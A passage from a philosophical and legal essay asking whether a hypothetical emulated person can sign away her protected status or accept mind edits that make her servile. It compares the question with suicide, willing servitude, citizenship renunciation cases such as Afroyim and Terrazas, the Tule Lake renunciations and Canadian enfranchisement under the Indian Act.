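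Ellerman could reply that destroying agency is different from transferring it, so Hutcheson's point about private judgement still holds. This is true, but it doesn't restore the objection, because the fraud Ellerman attacks is the pretence that agency has been transferred, and nobody has to pretend that under Offer C.

Hutcheson's second ground for calling a right inalienable, which Ellerman quotes but makes little use of, is that "no good in human life requires" its transfer. He would surely have denied that any human good requires an accountant to be unable to plan. This ground still applies after the edit, but it depends on whether the bargain is worth making. Ines may want the money for something she values more than her own future, and an outsider needs a reason to overrule her.

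Two other objections weaken in the same way. Kant's objection to coercion applies only if there is a will that can be coerced, and the edit would leave little of one. *Clyatt* would hardly apply either, since no one would have to force a mind to stay if it couldn't conceive a plan to leave. Offer C would escape the strongest legal and philosophical objections to slavery because it does more damage than slavery did.

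Mill's and Locke's arguments are stronger here. Offer C ends later liberty more completely than any sale, and Locke's premise about power over one's own life applies more directly to someone who destroys her own mind than to someone who sells her labour. But both arguments also apply to suicide, so how far they count against Offer C depends on whether accepting it is a kind of suicide and, if so, whether people may choose suicide.

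### Is Offer C closer to suicide than to slavery?

Feinberg's lecture asked whether someone with an inalienable right to life may have a friend end that life. He distinguished discretionary rights from mandatory ones. A discretionary right, such as the right to travel to Boston, leaves its holder free to use it or not. A mandatory right permits only one course, as when a child has both a right and a duty to go to school. If the right to life is mandatory, nobody may choose death, and the right is really a duty with a benefit attached. Feinberg thought mandatory rights reasonable for children but demeaning for adults.

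If the right to life is discretionary, a dying man who asks a friend to end his life releases that friend from the duty not to kill him. He gives up his life but keeps the right, because deciding when to die is one way of using it. Feinberg thought Jefferson and the other American founders very likely meant this by an unalienable right to life. On that reading, they would not have let the man renounce the right itself.

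The founders' view rules out Offer A, because Ines would abandon the right itself. It appears to allow Offer C, because she would only release the firm, on one occasion, from its duty not to alter her. She could therefore give up her mind, but she could not keep it and give up her claims. This is less strange than it sounds, since many countries treat humans the same way, neither punishing attempted suicide nor enforcing slavery contracts.

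There are two reasons to doubt that the comparison with euthanasia justifies Offer C. Feinberg's case concerned an ailing friend whose request was urgent and deliberate, whereas Ines is healthy and the party that carries out the edit profits from it. More importantly, a euthanasia patient can withdraw his request until he dies, and afterwards he no longer exists to regret it. After Offer C, a mind goes on running, perhaps for decades, but it can't withdraw its consent because the edit has made it unable to reconsider its course of life.

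How much this matters depends on what the remaining mind is like. If it has no experiences, Ines has in effect died and left her skills to the firm, much as people leave their bodies to medical schools. If it can still be bored, frightened or in pain, someone remains who has interests but cannot plan how to protect them. The closest human parallel is a person who agrees to severe brain damage for a fee. Offer C would then affect Ines's will much as suicide would, while giving the firm much of what a slave owner paid for.

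A saved copy of the unedited mind would change one step in Feinberg's reasoning. He noted that someone can give away his money or lock himself in a room and later regain his property or liberty, but nobody can destroy his life for a while and later reclaim it. An emulated person might come close to doing this, since someone could run Ines again from the saved copy. But the edited mind could not ask for this, so whoever held the copy would decide.

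The founders' view is also compatible with a ban. Feinberg thought a state could prohibit his spring festival without denying anyone's right to choose death. His reasons were that the festival would leave widows and orphans and that fear of disgrace would make men's willingness suspect. A legislature could forbid Offer C on the second ground. That argument would concern the pressure on people in Ines's position, and it would not show that her right to decide what happens to her mind is inalienable.

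### Offer B: a fault in the rule

After Offer B, Ines is a quicker accountant who can still plan, regret and negotiate. She agreed to an improvement, and any change in her status came from a legal definition.

A bride under coverture was in a similar position. She agreed to marry, which she may have had every reason to want, and the law took away her legal personality as a result. Ellerman classes coverture as a contract in which the wife gave up that personality, but for many brides the loss must have been simply a condition the law imposed on marriage. The modern democracies mostly abolished coverture in the later nineteenth century by changing the legal effect of marriage, and they left women free to marry. Ellerman's complaint, that the law gives a capable adult the role of something less, exactly describes Ines's situation after Offer B. It is a reason to object to the rule that ends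 her status, but not to the new modules.

The rule would be hard to justify under the Difference Test, which Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) propose in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. The test requires anyone who claims that one being deserves less moral consideration than another to point to a relevant difference between them. Schwitzgebel and Garza count only psychological and social properties, including past ones and relationships such as parenthood and citizenship. What a being is made of matters only through its effects on these. Ines does differ psychologically after the edit, but being a faster accountant is not a reason to have fewer rights.

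Schwitzgebel and Garza also argue by small steps. Replacing a damaged part of someone's brain with an artificial part that does the same job would not reduce her rights. Engineers could repeat the process until nothing natural remained, and she would still have the same rights. The modules in Offer B do the job better than the parts they replace, so the argument needs the extra premise that improving an ability doesn't lower a person's standing. That premise seems at least as secure as the original one. Schwitzgebel and Garza also assume that replacement preserves consciousness. If Ines's new modules did not preserve it, Offer B would turn into something like Offer C or worse.

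A legislature could answer that it needs a legal definition for practical reasons, such as stopping firms from passing off designed minds as human, and that every definition produces hard cases. That is a fair defence of drawing a line somewhere, but it doesn't justify letting the firm own or delete a mind on the wrong side of it. Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument also covers more than Ines's case. They wrote it to defend designed minds, and if it succeeds, a designed mind with Ines's psychology deserves the same moral consideration as she does. Someone who thinks that human origin matters in itself will reject the argument for that reason, although an emulated person's origin already differs somewhat from ordinary human birth.

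Ines's reasons for accepting also matter. If she wants the modules and regrets losing her status, the fault lies with the rule, even though she knew about it. But the firm might be paying only because she will lose her status. In that case the edit is a pretext, and Offer B is open to the same objections as Offer A. A court could test this by asking whether the firm would still have paid for an edit that left her status intact.

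### An edit that makes a mind content to serve

The firm might do better with an edit that changed only Ines's desires, so that she most wanted to do the firm's accounts. Her abilities would stay the same, as would whatever feature the law uses to define an emulated person. She would keep her status but seldom want to use it. If the firm then presented Offer A, she might well sign it happily. This would be engineered consent, meaning agreement that someone obtains by shaping the desires of the person who agrees.

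Philosophers have debated a version of this question for designed minds. In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), Stephen Petersen defends building artificial persons who want, by design, to do work that humans find unpleasant. He argues that a robot that longs for clean laundry is not a slave, because it does not work against its will. Breeders have given retrievers a love of fetching, and it would be unkind to stop the dogs from doing it. Petersen accepts that most people find it repulsive to engineer humans in this way, but he has trouble explaining what is wrong with it. The best explanation he finds is that such a servant leads a less fulfilling life. But that complaint applies only if the servant could have had a better life, and engineers who make a mind from scratch are choosing between this mind, a different one, or none.

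Ines is an existing person who could have had a better life. Petersen says engineering an existing person into a less fulfilling life than she would have had is clearly wrong. He also excludes changes to an existing person's desires that go against her earlier will. Because Ines agrees to the change, only the first, broader claim covers her, and it doesn't mention consent. People often take dull jobs for money, and we don't usually think the employer has wronged them by offering one.

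Petersen's defence also has conditions that the firm would dislike. He is strongly inclined to say that nobody can own a person, whatever she is made of. If a robot reasons its way out of its love of laundry, it must be free to leave, because forcing it to carry on would be slavery. His willing servants therefore keep the freedoms that Offer A would take away, and his argument doesn't support asking a contented Ines to renounce her status.

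Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that even this kind of servitude would be wrong. In *Against Willing Servitude* (2024), he grants that the servants are as intelligent as humans, enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral and could leave if they wanted. He argues that making them would still impair their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern themselves, for two reasons. All their desires depend on somebody else's, as when a servant vacuums because its owner wants a clean room, and their maker chose those desires to suit himself. Bales limits the argument to minds that begin life as servants and sets aside the overwriting of earlier desires, which is what would happen to Ines.

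Bales's objection to the content of the desires applies no matter who designed them. If the edit left Ines wanting only to please the firm, she would govern herself no better than a servant built that way. But he assumes that the servants have no other interests. If Ines came to love accountancy and kept her taste for opera and her feud with her brother, she would be like many people who love their jobs.

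His objection to the origin of the new desires is weaker in Ines's case. He borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which Ann is a naturally industrious graduate student and Beth is not. The dean hypnotises Beth and turns her into Ann's psychological twin, yet only Ann seems autonomous. On Mele's account, the hypnosis compels Beth because it bypasses her capacity to control her mental life. But if Beth had asked the dean to hypnotise her because she wanted to finish her thesis, she would have used that capacity, much as someone does who takes a drug to stop smoking. Ines could say the same, although if she could never shed her new desires, she would have used her self-control once to lose some of it.

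Bales himself prefers to ask whether the influence showed a lack of respect for the person's agency. By this test, it matters that Ines only partly designed herself. If she had written the edit herself because she loved bookkeeping, no one else would have shaped her will for their own purposes. But the firm proposes the edit, pays for it and profits from it, so her consent only partly answers the objection.

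The maker of a willing servant can say that the servant is no worse off, because otherwise it would never have existed. Bales replies that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off, as when a husband changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is out of the room. The firm can't use the maker's defence, because Ines would have gone on living as she was without the edit. But unlike the wife, Ines agreed to the change, which no mind can do before it exists, so the firm can appeal to her consent instead.

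In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend that designers of minds with human-level moral claims give them self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than the designers' own. They worry especially about minds made to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators. The firm's engineers could adapt this policy by giving Ines a taste for accounts, but one she could later lose. This edit would be easier to defend than a permanent one, and the firm would have to keep treating her well enough that she stayed.

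An edit without that freedom also defeats Frederick's case for voluntary servitude as an experiment, because an edit that guarantees contentment fixes the result in advance. Mill treats a person's voluntary choice as evidence that she finds the life endurable, but Ines's staying with the firm would mostly be evidence that the edit had worked.

### Can Ines wrong herself?

If Ines chooses freely and the firm treats her well, the remaining objection is that she fails to respect herself. In a 1973 article on servility, the philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who devotes herself entirely to serving her husband, buying the clothes he prefers and inviting the guests he wants. According to Bales, Hill attributes what is wrong to her lack of self-respect. The example challenges a defence of Ines that rests on consent and contentment, because the wife may be contented and nobody forces her to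 defer.

However, the wife is already servile when she defers, while Ines need not be servile when she agrees to the edit. She might agree in order to pay for a friend's medical care, and a person can make a sacrifice like that while respecting herself. Only the edit would then make her servile. To condemn her choice, Hill's supporters would have to say that she owes it to herself not to become servile.

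This raises the puzzle that led Feinberg to set suicide aside and discuss euthanasia. If Ines owes herself a duty, it seems she could release herself from it, as a creditor can forgive a debt. If she can't, and breaks it, she would be both the wrongdoer and the victim, with a grievance against herself. Feinberg noted that many writers since Aristotle have found this incoherent. A supporter of Hill could answer that self-respect is a response to the value of a person's agency, and that Ines can't cancel that value by ceasing to care about it. Bales similarly thinks that the right kind of agency itself calls for respect.

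Even if that answer succeeds, it would be a weak reason to void the edit. The deferential wife breaks no law, and few people would want a court to annul her marriage. The argument is stronger against a later renunciation. A court would have good reason to disregard Ines's signature on Offer A if the firm had first paid to make her enjoy signing.

The table shows how far each objection reaches when Ines understands what she is agreeing to and nobody threatens her.

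| Objection | Offer A: renunciation | Offer B: disqualifying edit | Offer C: capacity-removing edit | Edit for contentment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law gives a capable person a lesser role (Ellerman) | Holds | Holds against the rule that ends her status | Fails, because the capacity is gone | Applies only if she then renounces |
| Someone must compel her to stay (*Clyatt*) | Holds once the firm uses force | Holds once the firm uses force | Largely fails, because she can't plan to leave | Fails while she wants to stay |
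| She gives up all later liberty in one act (Mill) | Holds unless she can register again | Holds only if she can't recover her status | Holds most strongly | Holds if she can't shed the new desires |
| Hardship may drive people to accept (the Arkansas court) | Supports a general rule, though Ines is not poor | Supports a rule against pretexts | Supports a general rule, with more at stake | Supports a general rule |
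| She fails to respect herself (Hill, Bales) | Depends on her reasons | Fails | Depends on her reasons | Holds if she keeps no desires of her own |

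## When may people give up their citizenship?

Courts refuse to enforce a contract of slavery, but the law lets people give up some other legal statuses. Citizenship is the closest model for a protected status that its holder can renounce. The state confers it, many rights depend on it, and a person can end it by a formal declaration that leaves her mind unchanged, as Offer A would leave Ines's. States once refused to let anyone renounce citizenship. The conditions they impose today suggest what a law on renouncing protected status might require, but no court has considered such a law, and any conclusion about Ines drawn from citizenship is an inference.

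### Allegiance for life

Under English common law, subjects could not give up their allegiance on their own. In a passage of his *Commentaries* (1765), reprinted in the University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 4 (Citizenship)*, Blackstone wrote that everyone born in the king's dominions owed him allegiance from birth, as a "debt of gratitude" for protecting them as infants, when they could not protect themselves. Moving to France or China did not cancel this allegiance, and a man who swore loyalty to another prince owed service to both through his own fault. Only the legislature could release him. A foreigner living in England also owed the king allegiance, but only until he left.

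In Hohfeld's terms, the subject had no power to end his status, just as nobody today has the power to sell their liberty. But the ban on slavery contracts protects the person who signs, whereas perpetual allegiance protected the king's claim to a subject's service. The Royal Navy relied on this doctrine before the War of 1812, when it seized sailors from American ships because it held that a man born British remained British. An inalienable status can therefore trap its holder. If protected status carried heavy duties, such as a special tax, Ines might have good reasons to give it up.

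In the 1790s, many members of Congress still held the English view and doubted that a citizen could renounce his citizenship at all, according to Justice Hugo Black's history in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Afroyim v. Rusk* (1967). By 1818 almost none did, yet the House defeated a bill that would have let people renounce before a district court and then leave the country. One opponent feared that citizens would use it to avoid military service in wartime. Congressman Lowndes of South Carolina argued that a legislature that decides how a citizen may give up his rights is also deciding how he can lose them, and that it would next list acts from which it would presume that he meant to renounce his citizenship.

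In the 1860s, France and several German states tried to conscript emigrants who had become American citizens and returned to visit. In 1867 Britain charged two naturalised Americans, John Warren and Augustine Costello, over their part in the Fenian movement for Irish independence. The U.S. Congress responded in July 1868 with the Expatriation Act, whose preamble calls expatriation "a natural and inherent right of all people" and indispensable to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. The Act required the government to protect naturalised citizens abroad as it protected native-born ones. If a foreign state wrongfully imprisoned an American, the President had to demand the prisoner's release and could use any necessary means short of war.

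Congress was therefore mainly defending immigrants against the kings they had left, and it gave Americans no procedure for leaving the United States. Representative Van Trump of Ohio proposed one, but the House rejected it. Nathaniel Banks, who chaired the committee that drafted the Act, explained that no government has the right to control a natural right. The preamble uses the Declaration of Independence's language for unalienable rights, but applies it to the freedom to leave a status.

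### What the government has to prove

Lowndes's fear came true in the twentieth century. Under the Citizenship Act of 1907 and the laws that followed it, Americans could lose their citizenship by doing any act on a growing list, which from 1940 included voting in a foreign election. In *Savorgnan v. United States* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court applied these rules to an American woman who had taken Italian citizenship in connection with her marriage and then lived abroad. The Court held that a competent adult who voluntarily and knowingly did a listed act lost her citizenship even if she had never meant to.

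Afroyim, a Polish-born painter who had become an American in 1926, moved to Israel in 1950 and voted in a parliamentary election the next year. When he tried to renew his American passport in 1960, the State Department refused because of that vote. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour, five to four. Justice Black's majority opinion held that under the Fourteenth Amendment a citizen keeps his citizenship unless he voluntarily gives it up. The senators who added the citizenship clause wanted to stop later Congresses from taking citizenship away from Black Americans, and citizenship would not be secure if Congress could cancel it for some other reason. Justice Black also thought it absurd that, in a country where the people are sovereign, the citizens who happened to hold office could take citizenship away from the others.

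Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. He found the history inconclusive and noted that "voluntary" is ambiguous. It can mean that someone intended to give up her citizenship, or only that nobody forced her to do the thing that made her lose it. Afroyim had certainly voted voluntarily in the weaker sense.

In *Vance v. Terrazas* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government must prove not only that a person performed an act of expatriation, but also that he intended to give up his citizenship. Laurence Terrazas was a citizen of both the United States and Mexico from birth. In 1970, as a 22-year-old student in Monterrey, he applied for a certificate of Mexican nationality. The application contained an oath of obedience to Mexico and a sentence renouncing any other citizenship, with a blank where someone had filled in the United States. The Court rejected the State Department's argument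 that the oath was enough because it was inherently inconsistent with remaining an American.

An official or judge now decides such a case in three steps. First, the person must have done one of the acts listed in the statute, such as taking a foreign oath or formally renouncing her citizenship. Second, she must have done it voluntarily. The law presumes that she did, so she has to prove duress if she claims it. Third, whoever claims that she lost her citizenship must show, from her words or by fair inference from her conduct, that she more likely than not meant to give it up.

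Several justices thought this protected citizens too little. Justice Thurgood Marshall wanted a higher standard, clear and convincing evidence of intent. He quoted Chief Justice Earl Warren's remark, in an earlier case about a man who had lost his citizenship as a punishment, that the expatriate "has lost the right to have rights". Justice Brennan, in *Vance v. Terrazas*, would have held that a citizen by birth can lose that status only by formally renouncing it. The majority accepted the lower standard partly because proceedings over citizenship do not threaten anyone's liberty. That reason would not apply to a status that protects its holder from being owned, so a court that followed the majority's reasoning should demand stronger proof before ending Ines's status.

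### Renouncing today

An American who wants to renounce citizenship in peacetime must normally do so abroad. According to the U.S. State Department's *Relinquishing U.S. Nationality Abroad*, she reads the official information about the consequences, attends two interviews with a consular or diplomatic officer, completes the forms and takes an oath in person. The officer then sends the file and a recommendation to the State Department, which decides.

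Some members of the public asked the U.S. State Department to allow renunciation by video. In its *Schedule of Fees for Consular Services* (2026), the department replied that an officer can most readily judge in person whether someone is acting voluntarily and understands how serious the step is. The same rule cut the renunciation fee from $2,350 to $450 from 13 April 2026. The fee had been $450 from 2010 until 2014, when the department raised it to cover its costs after requests increased sharply. The department estimates that about 4,661 people apply each year, according to Fox News' *State Department cuts fee to renounce US citizenship by 80% to $450*.

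Many people who renounce want to escape the duties of citizenship. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and 880 of the 910 comments on the proposed fee complained about this or about the cost of complying. Some described struggling to open a bank account or get a mortgage in the country where they lived because of American reporting rules. Their position is a mild version of that of emigrants under Blackstone's doctrine. They can leave the country, but they remain subject to its demands until they renounce.

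The U.S. State Department also warns that people cannot renounce their citizenship and keep some of its rights. In a 1998 case, a man named Colon took the oath of renunciation but wanted to keep his right to live in the United States, and a federal court refused to order the department to certify his loss of nationality. Once the department has issued a certificate, only a successful appeal or review can undo it, except that someone who renounced before turning eighteen can regain citizenship by asking within six months of that birthday. A former citizen may need a visa to visit, and may still owe taxes and military service. No one can renounce for someone else, even for their own child or for an adult in their care who lacks the capacity to decide. This rule would also bear on what Ines may sign away for a copy.

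The procedure is more careful than the one for most contracts, but an interview can detect only some kinds of pressure. The United States learned this from an earlier law.

### Tule Lake

During the Second World War, the American government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast and held them in camps. Edward Ennis, a Justice Department lawyer, feared that the courts would find the detention of citizens unconstitutional. At the time, Americans could renounce their citizenship only before a diplomat overseas. The department drafted a bill to let them do so at home in wartime, with the Attorney General's approval. Ennis hoped that militants in the camps would use it, so that the government could keep detaining them and then deport them to Japan. He expected between one and three thousand to renounce.

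The Renunciation Act became law on 1 July 1944. While the Senate was considering it, one senator wanted to add the word "voluntarily", but dropped the proposal when a colleague pointed out that existing law already required renunciation to be voluntary. The safeguards were much like the modern ones. Each applicant signed a statement that he understood he would lose all the rights of nationality, and then attended a hearing.

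More than 5,500 people renounced their American citizenship. Nearly all of them were at Tule Lake, a camp in northern California where the government had gathered those it considered disloyal. They had lost their homes and jobs, and did not know what would happen to them if they remained American and interned. Minoru Kiyota, who renounced and soon regretted it, recalled that an FBI agent had put him through a degrading interrogation and that guards and gangs had terrorised him at Tule Lake. He said he had wanted only to express his fury at the government.

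After World War II, a San Francisco lawyer, Wayne Collins, sued on behalf of thousands of Japanese Americans who had renounced their U.S. citizenship. In 1948 a federal judge cancelled his clients' renunciations as a group, but an appeals court ruled that most of the cases had to be decided one at a time. By the 1960s, the courts and a Justice Department review had restored the citizenship of nearly 5,000 people, generally because they had renounced under duress. Others had renounced willingly, including Joseph Kurihara, who went to Japan and lived there for the rest of his life.

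An officer who questioned Kiyota closely might have found that he understood the form and, at that moment, wanted to sign it. A requirement of specific intent would not have protected him. His renunciation was invalid because of the situation in which the government had put him, much as Virginia's own laws had put pressure on Walker Fitch. In 1951 the appeals court held that conditions at the camp raised a presumption that the renunciations were involuntary, which the government had to rebut. Ten years later, Congress wrote into law the opposite general presumption, that renunciations are voluntary. Under a similar law, Ines would have to prove duress even if she had renounced while the firm controlled the computer she ran on. The pressure that employers could put on emulated persons as a group is a further problem.

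Ennis later changed sides. He argued Afroyim's case before the Supreme Court in 1967.

### People with no other nationality

Terrazas would still have been a Mexican citizen if he had lost his American citizenship. Someone with only one nationality becomes stateless when she renounces it, and states disagree about whether to allow this.

The 1961 United Nations Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness limits renunciation in the countries that have joined it. Under Article 7, if a country's law permits people to renounce their nationality, the renunciation has no effect unless the person already has another nationality or acquires one. The article makes an exception where this would conflict with the right to leave a country or to seek asylum. Article 5 applies the same condition to some losses of nationality that the person did not request, such as those caused by marriage, divorce or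 adoption.

The United States has not joined the Convention, and it allows people to make themselves stateless. The State Department only warns them that they may lose the protection of any government, have no passport, and find it hard to work, rent a home, marry, get medical care or go to school. This fits the principle of 1868. If leaving is a natural right, it seems wrong to deny it to people no other country has agreed to accept. The American rule also avoids bringing back perpetual allegiance for people with only one citizenship.

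The Convention's drafters put more weight on what happens after a person gives up her citizenship. If she becomes stateless, there may be no country that must admit her, and the country she happens to be in may bear the burden of her choice. She may also be unable to correct a mistake, because no country has to give her a nationality later. Black raised a similar fear in *Afroyim*, writing that losing citizenship could leave a man without a country. But he was describing what a government might do to an unwilling citizen, and his argument does not show that a government should stop someone who wants to give up citizenship.

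### Ines's offers under these rules

Together, American law and the Convention set three conditions for giving up a status. The person must act voluntarily, specifically intend to lose the status, and not end up without any status. American law requires only the first two.

Ines would probably satisfy both American conditions if she signed the renunciation in Offer A, since she understands it and nobody threatens her. A careful officer would still ask what she expected to happen next. If the firm had promised never to delete her and she believed she could enforce that promise, she would resemble Colon, who wanted to give up a status but keep its benefits. The officer could reasonably refuse to register her renunciation until she understood that she might be unable to enforce the promise without legal standing.

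Offer A has more difficulty meeting the requirement that Ines keep some status, because she has no other protected status. A law modelled on Article 7 would make her signature ineffective until she acquired one, whereas a law modelled on American practice would let her go ahead after a warning.

Under Offer B, Ines accepts new modules and loses her status because she no longer fits the definition. If the law followed *Savorgnan*, her knowing agreement to the edit would be enough, whatever her reasons. If it followed *Terrazas*, the state would also have to prove that she meant to give up her status. Knowing that a choice will have a consequence is different from intending it, as when a patient accepts a drug knowing that her hair will fall out. Ines could say that she wanted to be a better accountant and accepted the modules despite the legal consequence. Evidence that the firm was paying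 her to lose her status would help the state's case. A version of Article 5 would protect her whatever she had intended, by suspending the loss until she had another status.

The analogy is imperfect because American citizenship usually rests on a past event, birth or naturalisation, which nothing a person does later can undo, while a definition of emulated persons based on how their minds are built would depend on a feature that Ines could lose. A legislature could then argue that it had taken nothing from her and that she no longer qualified. But Congress could have made the same argument about Afroyim by defining a citizen as someone who had never voted abroad, and the Court would hardly have accepted it.

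How well a status is protected also depends on its source. *Afroyim* relied on the Constitution, while a legislature would probably create protected status by ordinary statute. In *Rogers v. Bellei* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a law that ended the citizenship of a man born in Italy to an American mother because he had not lived in the United States long enough. His citizenship came from a statute, not the Fourteenth Amendment, so Congress could attach conditions to it. By the same reasoning, a legislature could make Ines's status lapse after an edit without asking what she intended. She would get the protection of *Terrazas* only if the legislature included it or a constitution guaranteed her status.

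### Why can people renounce citizenship but not sell themselves?

An American citizen may permanently give up her citizenship for any reason, even if this leaves her stateless, but she may not sell herself into slavery, even to a kind master for a single year. None of the judges in the cases above compared these two rules, but their decisions suggest an explanation for the difference.

Renouncing citizenship is at least as final as a slavery contract, so the difference between them cannot be permanence, though Mill's argument would suggest it is. The difference also cannot be how much the person loses, at least on any simple measure, because some slaves in Rio's examples were administrators with good prospects, while some stateless people have none.

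One difference is that a person who renounces her citizenship remains a person and keeps the legal protections that don't depend on citizenship. She can still own property, make contracts and sue, even if officials sometimes make this difficult. The Constitution guarantees due process to any "person", citizen or not, and the Thirteenth Amendment protects foreigners as well as Americans from peonage. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights also grants its rights to everyone.

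Renunciation also differs from self-sale in that the state loses its claim to the person's allegiance without anyone else gaining a right to direct her life. In the Expatriation Act, Congress would not let a foreign king keep his claim to someone who had left, much as the Court in *Clyatt* would not let a creditor hold someone who wanted to leave. If both were meant to protect people's ability to leave, the law can consistently permit renunciation and refuse to allow self-sale.

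Warren's description of citizenship as the right to have rights is the main reason to doubt this picture. He thought that a stateless person could never know what discriminations a government might impose on him, or when it might end his existence in his own country. If he was right, the protections people keep without citizenship are weaker in practice than on paper, and the American rule lets people take a larger risk than officials can explain in two interviews. That is an argument for the Convention's approach to human beings. It also means that those protections would have to hold in practice before Ines could safely rely on the example of citizenship.

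Offer A fails on both counts. Ines would join the designed minds, which by assumption have no right not to be owned or deleted. Without a special exception, the laws already in force in Tennessee and Utah would probably deny her ordinary personhood too. She would also lose her way out, because the firm could do as it liked with the computer she ran on. The document she signed would look like a renunciation of citizenship, but its effect would be close to that of a sale.

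Ines's position might be better if another state also recognised emulated persons and had already registered her as one. Giving up her status at home would then look more like what Terrazas did. But a former American with a Mexican passport can usually fly to Mexico, while Ines runs wherever someone chooses to run her. If the firm kept her on a server at home, her foreign status might entitle her to no more than a diplomatic protest. For the comparison to hold, she would need an enforceable right to move her running mind, and any stored copies of it, to the country that still protected her.

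A legislature could also divide the status instead of following the all-or-nothing rule that defeated Colon's claim. It could let Ines give up a pension or the right to vote while she kept her rights against being owned, deleted or altered without consent. She would then be like someone who gives up citizenship but remains a legal person.

The same result would follow if the law gave those basic rights to every mind with human-level abilities, whatever its origin. Protected status would then only add to those rights, so renouncing it would give the firm no power over Ines. Whether emulated persons can safely be free to renounce their status therefore depends more on how the law treats designed minds than on the quality of their consent.

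## Can one person's choice take status away from their copies and descendants?

Rousseau argued that even if a man could sell himself, he could not sell his children, because they are born free and only they may dispose of their liberty. Rousseau allowed that while they are too young to decide, a father may accept terms in their name for their safety and welfare, but he may not give them away irrevocably. Locke had already written in the *Second Treatise* that a man's promises cannot bind his children or posterity.

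Both men were rejecting the old rule that a slave's child was a slave. Samuel Pufendorf had defended it in the seventeenth century with two arguments. First, the mother's captor could have killed her, so the child owed its existence to his restraint. Second, the mother owned nothing and her master had to feed the child for years before its work was worth anything, so the child could not leave without his consent. Pufendorf conceded that such children had done nothing to deserve servitude, and thought a master should treat them no worse than servants hired for life.

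Pufendorf's first argument has the same form as the maker's defence of willing servitude, and Bales's reply applies to both. The second supports less than he wanted, because a debt for food and lodging is limited and anyone who works long enough pays it off. A firm could make the same argument about a copy of Ines, since someone has to pay for the computer she runs on, but the copy could prepare tax returns from her first minute and would soon cover her costs.

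### Citizenship and children

American citizenship law follows Rousseau for living children. Marie Elizabeth Elg was born in Brooklyn in 1907 to Swedish parents, a year after her father became an American citizen. Her mother took her to Sweden in 1911. Her father followed in 1922, resumed his Swedish nationality, and in 1934 told an American consul that he no longer wished to be an American. Elg had returned to the United States at twenty-one on an American passport, but in 1935 the Department of Labor told her she was an alien and threatened to deport her.

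In *Perkins v. Elg* (1939), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Marie Elg, who was born in Brooklyn, was still a U.S. citizen. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes reasoned that expatriation requires a voluntary act, and that a child whose parents take her abroad has not performed one. Elg had a right to choose her citizenship when she came of age, and she chose to remain American by coming back. Because she was a citizen by birth, her citizenship also did not depend on what her father did with his.

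Congress similarly gives minors who renounce their citizenship for themselves six months after their eighteenth birthday to reverse the decision. Someone who renounced at seventeen can reverse it even if she remembers the consul's questions and the oath perfectly well.

Some countries let one person's loss of nationality spread to their spouse or children. Article 6 of the 1961 statelessness Convention allows this only if the spouse or children have another nationality or acquire one. This keeps them from becoming stateless, but they can still lose a nationality they wanted to keep.

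If an American renounces citizenship and later has a child abroad, the child gets no American citizenship from that parent, because the parent must be a citizen when the child is born. The child had no say in this, but she has not lost a status she held. She will usually have a nationality from her other parent or her birthplace, and Article 1 of the Convention requires member states to provide one for people born on their territory who would otherwise be stateless.

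Virginia's 1856 statute on voluntary enslavement also drew the line at birth. The existing children of a woman who enslaved herself stayed free, but any she bore afterwards were slaves under the general rule that a slave's child was a slave. Whether such a line is acceptable therefore depends on what the later child has in place of the status her parent gave up.

### Enfranchisement in Canada

For more than a century, Canadian law let a man's choice end the status of his wife and children. The Indian Act, first passed in 1876, governs members of First Nations whom the federal government registers as "Indians", the term the law still uses. Registration brings benefits such as some tax exemptions and treaty rights to hunt and fish, but it also brought severe restrictions. Most people on reserves could not vote in federal elections until 1960, and federal officials controlled their land and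 money.

A man could leave this status through a procedure called enfranchisement, which began with the Gradual Civilization Act of 1857. According to the government's historical *Legislation Manual*, his wife and children were automatically enfranchised with him, and the documents did not have to list their names. From 1918, unmarried women and widows could also apply, together with their minor unmarried children. From 1951, the law required an order to name a man's wife and children before they lost their status, according to Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Background on Indian registration*, but they did not have to be asked.

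The government also enfranchised people who had not applied. Between 1876 and 1920 it could do this to anyone who earned a university degree or entered the clergy, and their wives and children lost status too. From 1920 to 1922 and from 1933 to 1951, it had a wider power to enfranchise people whom officials thought should not be on band lists. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Enfranchisement* calls it unpopular and a failure. Under a separate rule dating from 1869, a woman lost her status if she married a man without it, and their children had none.

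Few people chose enfranchisement. EBSCO's *Voting rights of Canadian Indigenous peoples* counts 102 between 1867 and 1920, and The Canadian Encyclopedia also describes the number as relatively small, well below the number of women who lost status by marrying. Many First Nations people valued Indian status despite its burdens. In 1969 the government proposed to abolish it in the name of equality, but withdrew the plan the next year after strong opposition. The Royal Commission on Aboriginal Peoples, in its chapter *The Indian Act*, quotes the Cree leader Harold Cardinal, who called the Act discriminatory "from start to finish" but would rather have lived under it than surrender the rights that went with it.

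Those who did apply often had their families in mind. Sharon Nicholas's grandfather gave up his status in 1944 to keep his children out of residential schools, where Canada sent Indigenous children to assimilate them. CFJC Today's *B.C. court gives parliament 10-month deadline to make Indian Act comply* (2025) reports that his children lost their status as well. Rousseau said a father may accept terms for his children's welfare but not irrevocable ones, and irrevocable terms were the only ones available to Nicholas's grandfather.

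Parliament abolished enfranchisement in 1985. People who had lost their status individually, by application or by compulsion, could get it back, but people enfranchised as part of a group could not. The same law divided registered people into two categories. Someone with two parents entitled to registration comes under section 6(1), and someone with one parent under 6(1) and another who is not entitled comes under 6(2). Both receive the same services, but a 6(2) parent cannot pass status to a child they have with someone who is not entitled. Canadians call this the second-generation cut-off.

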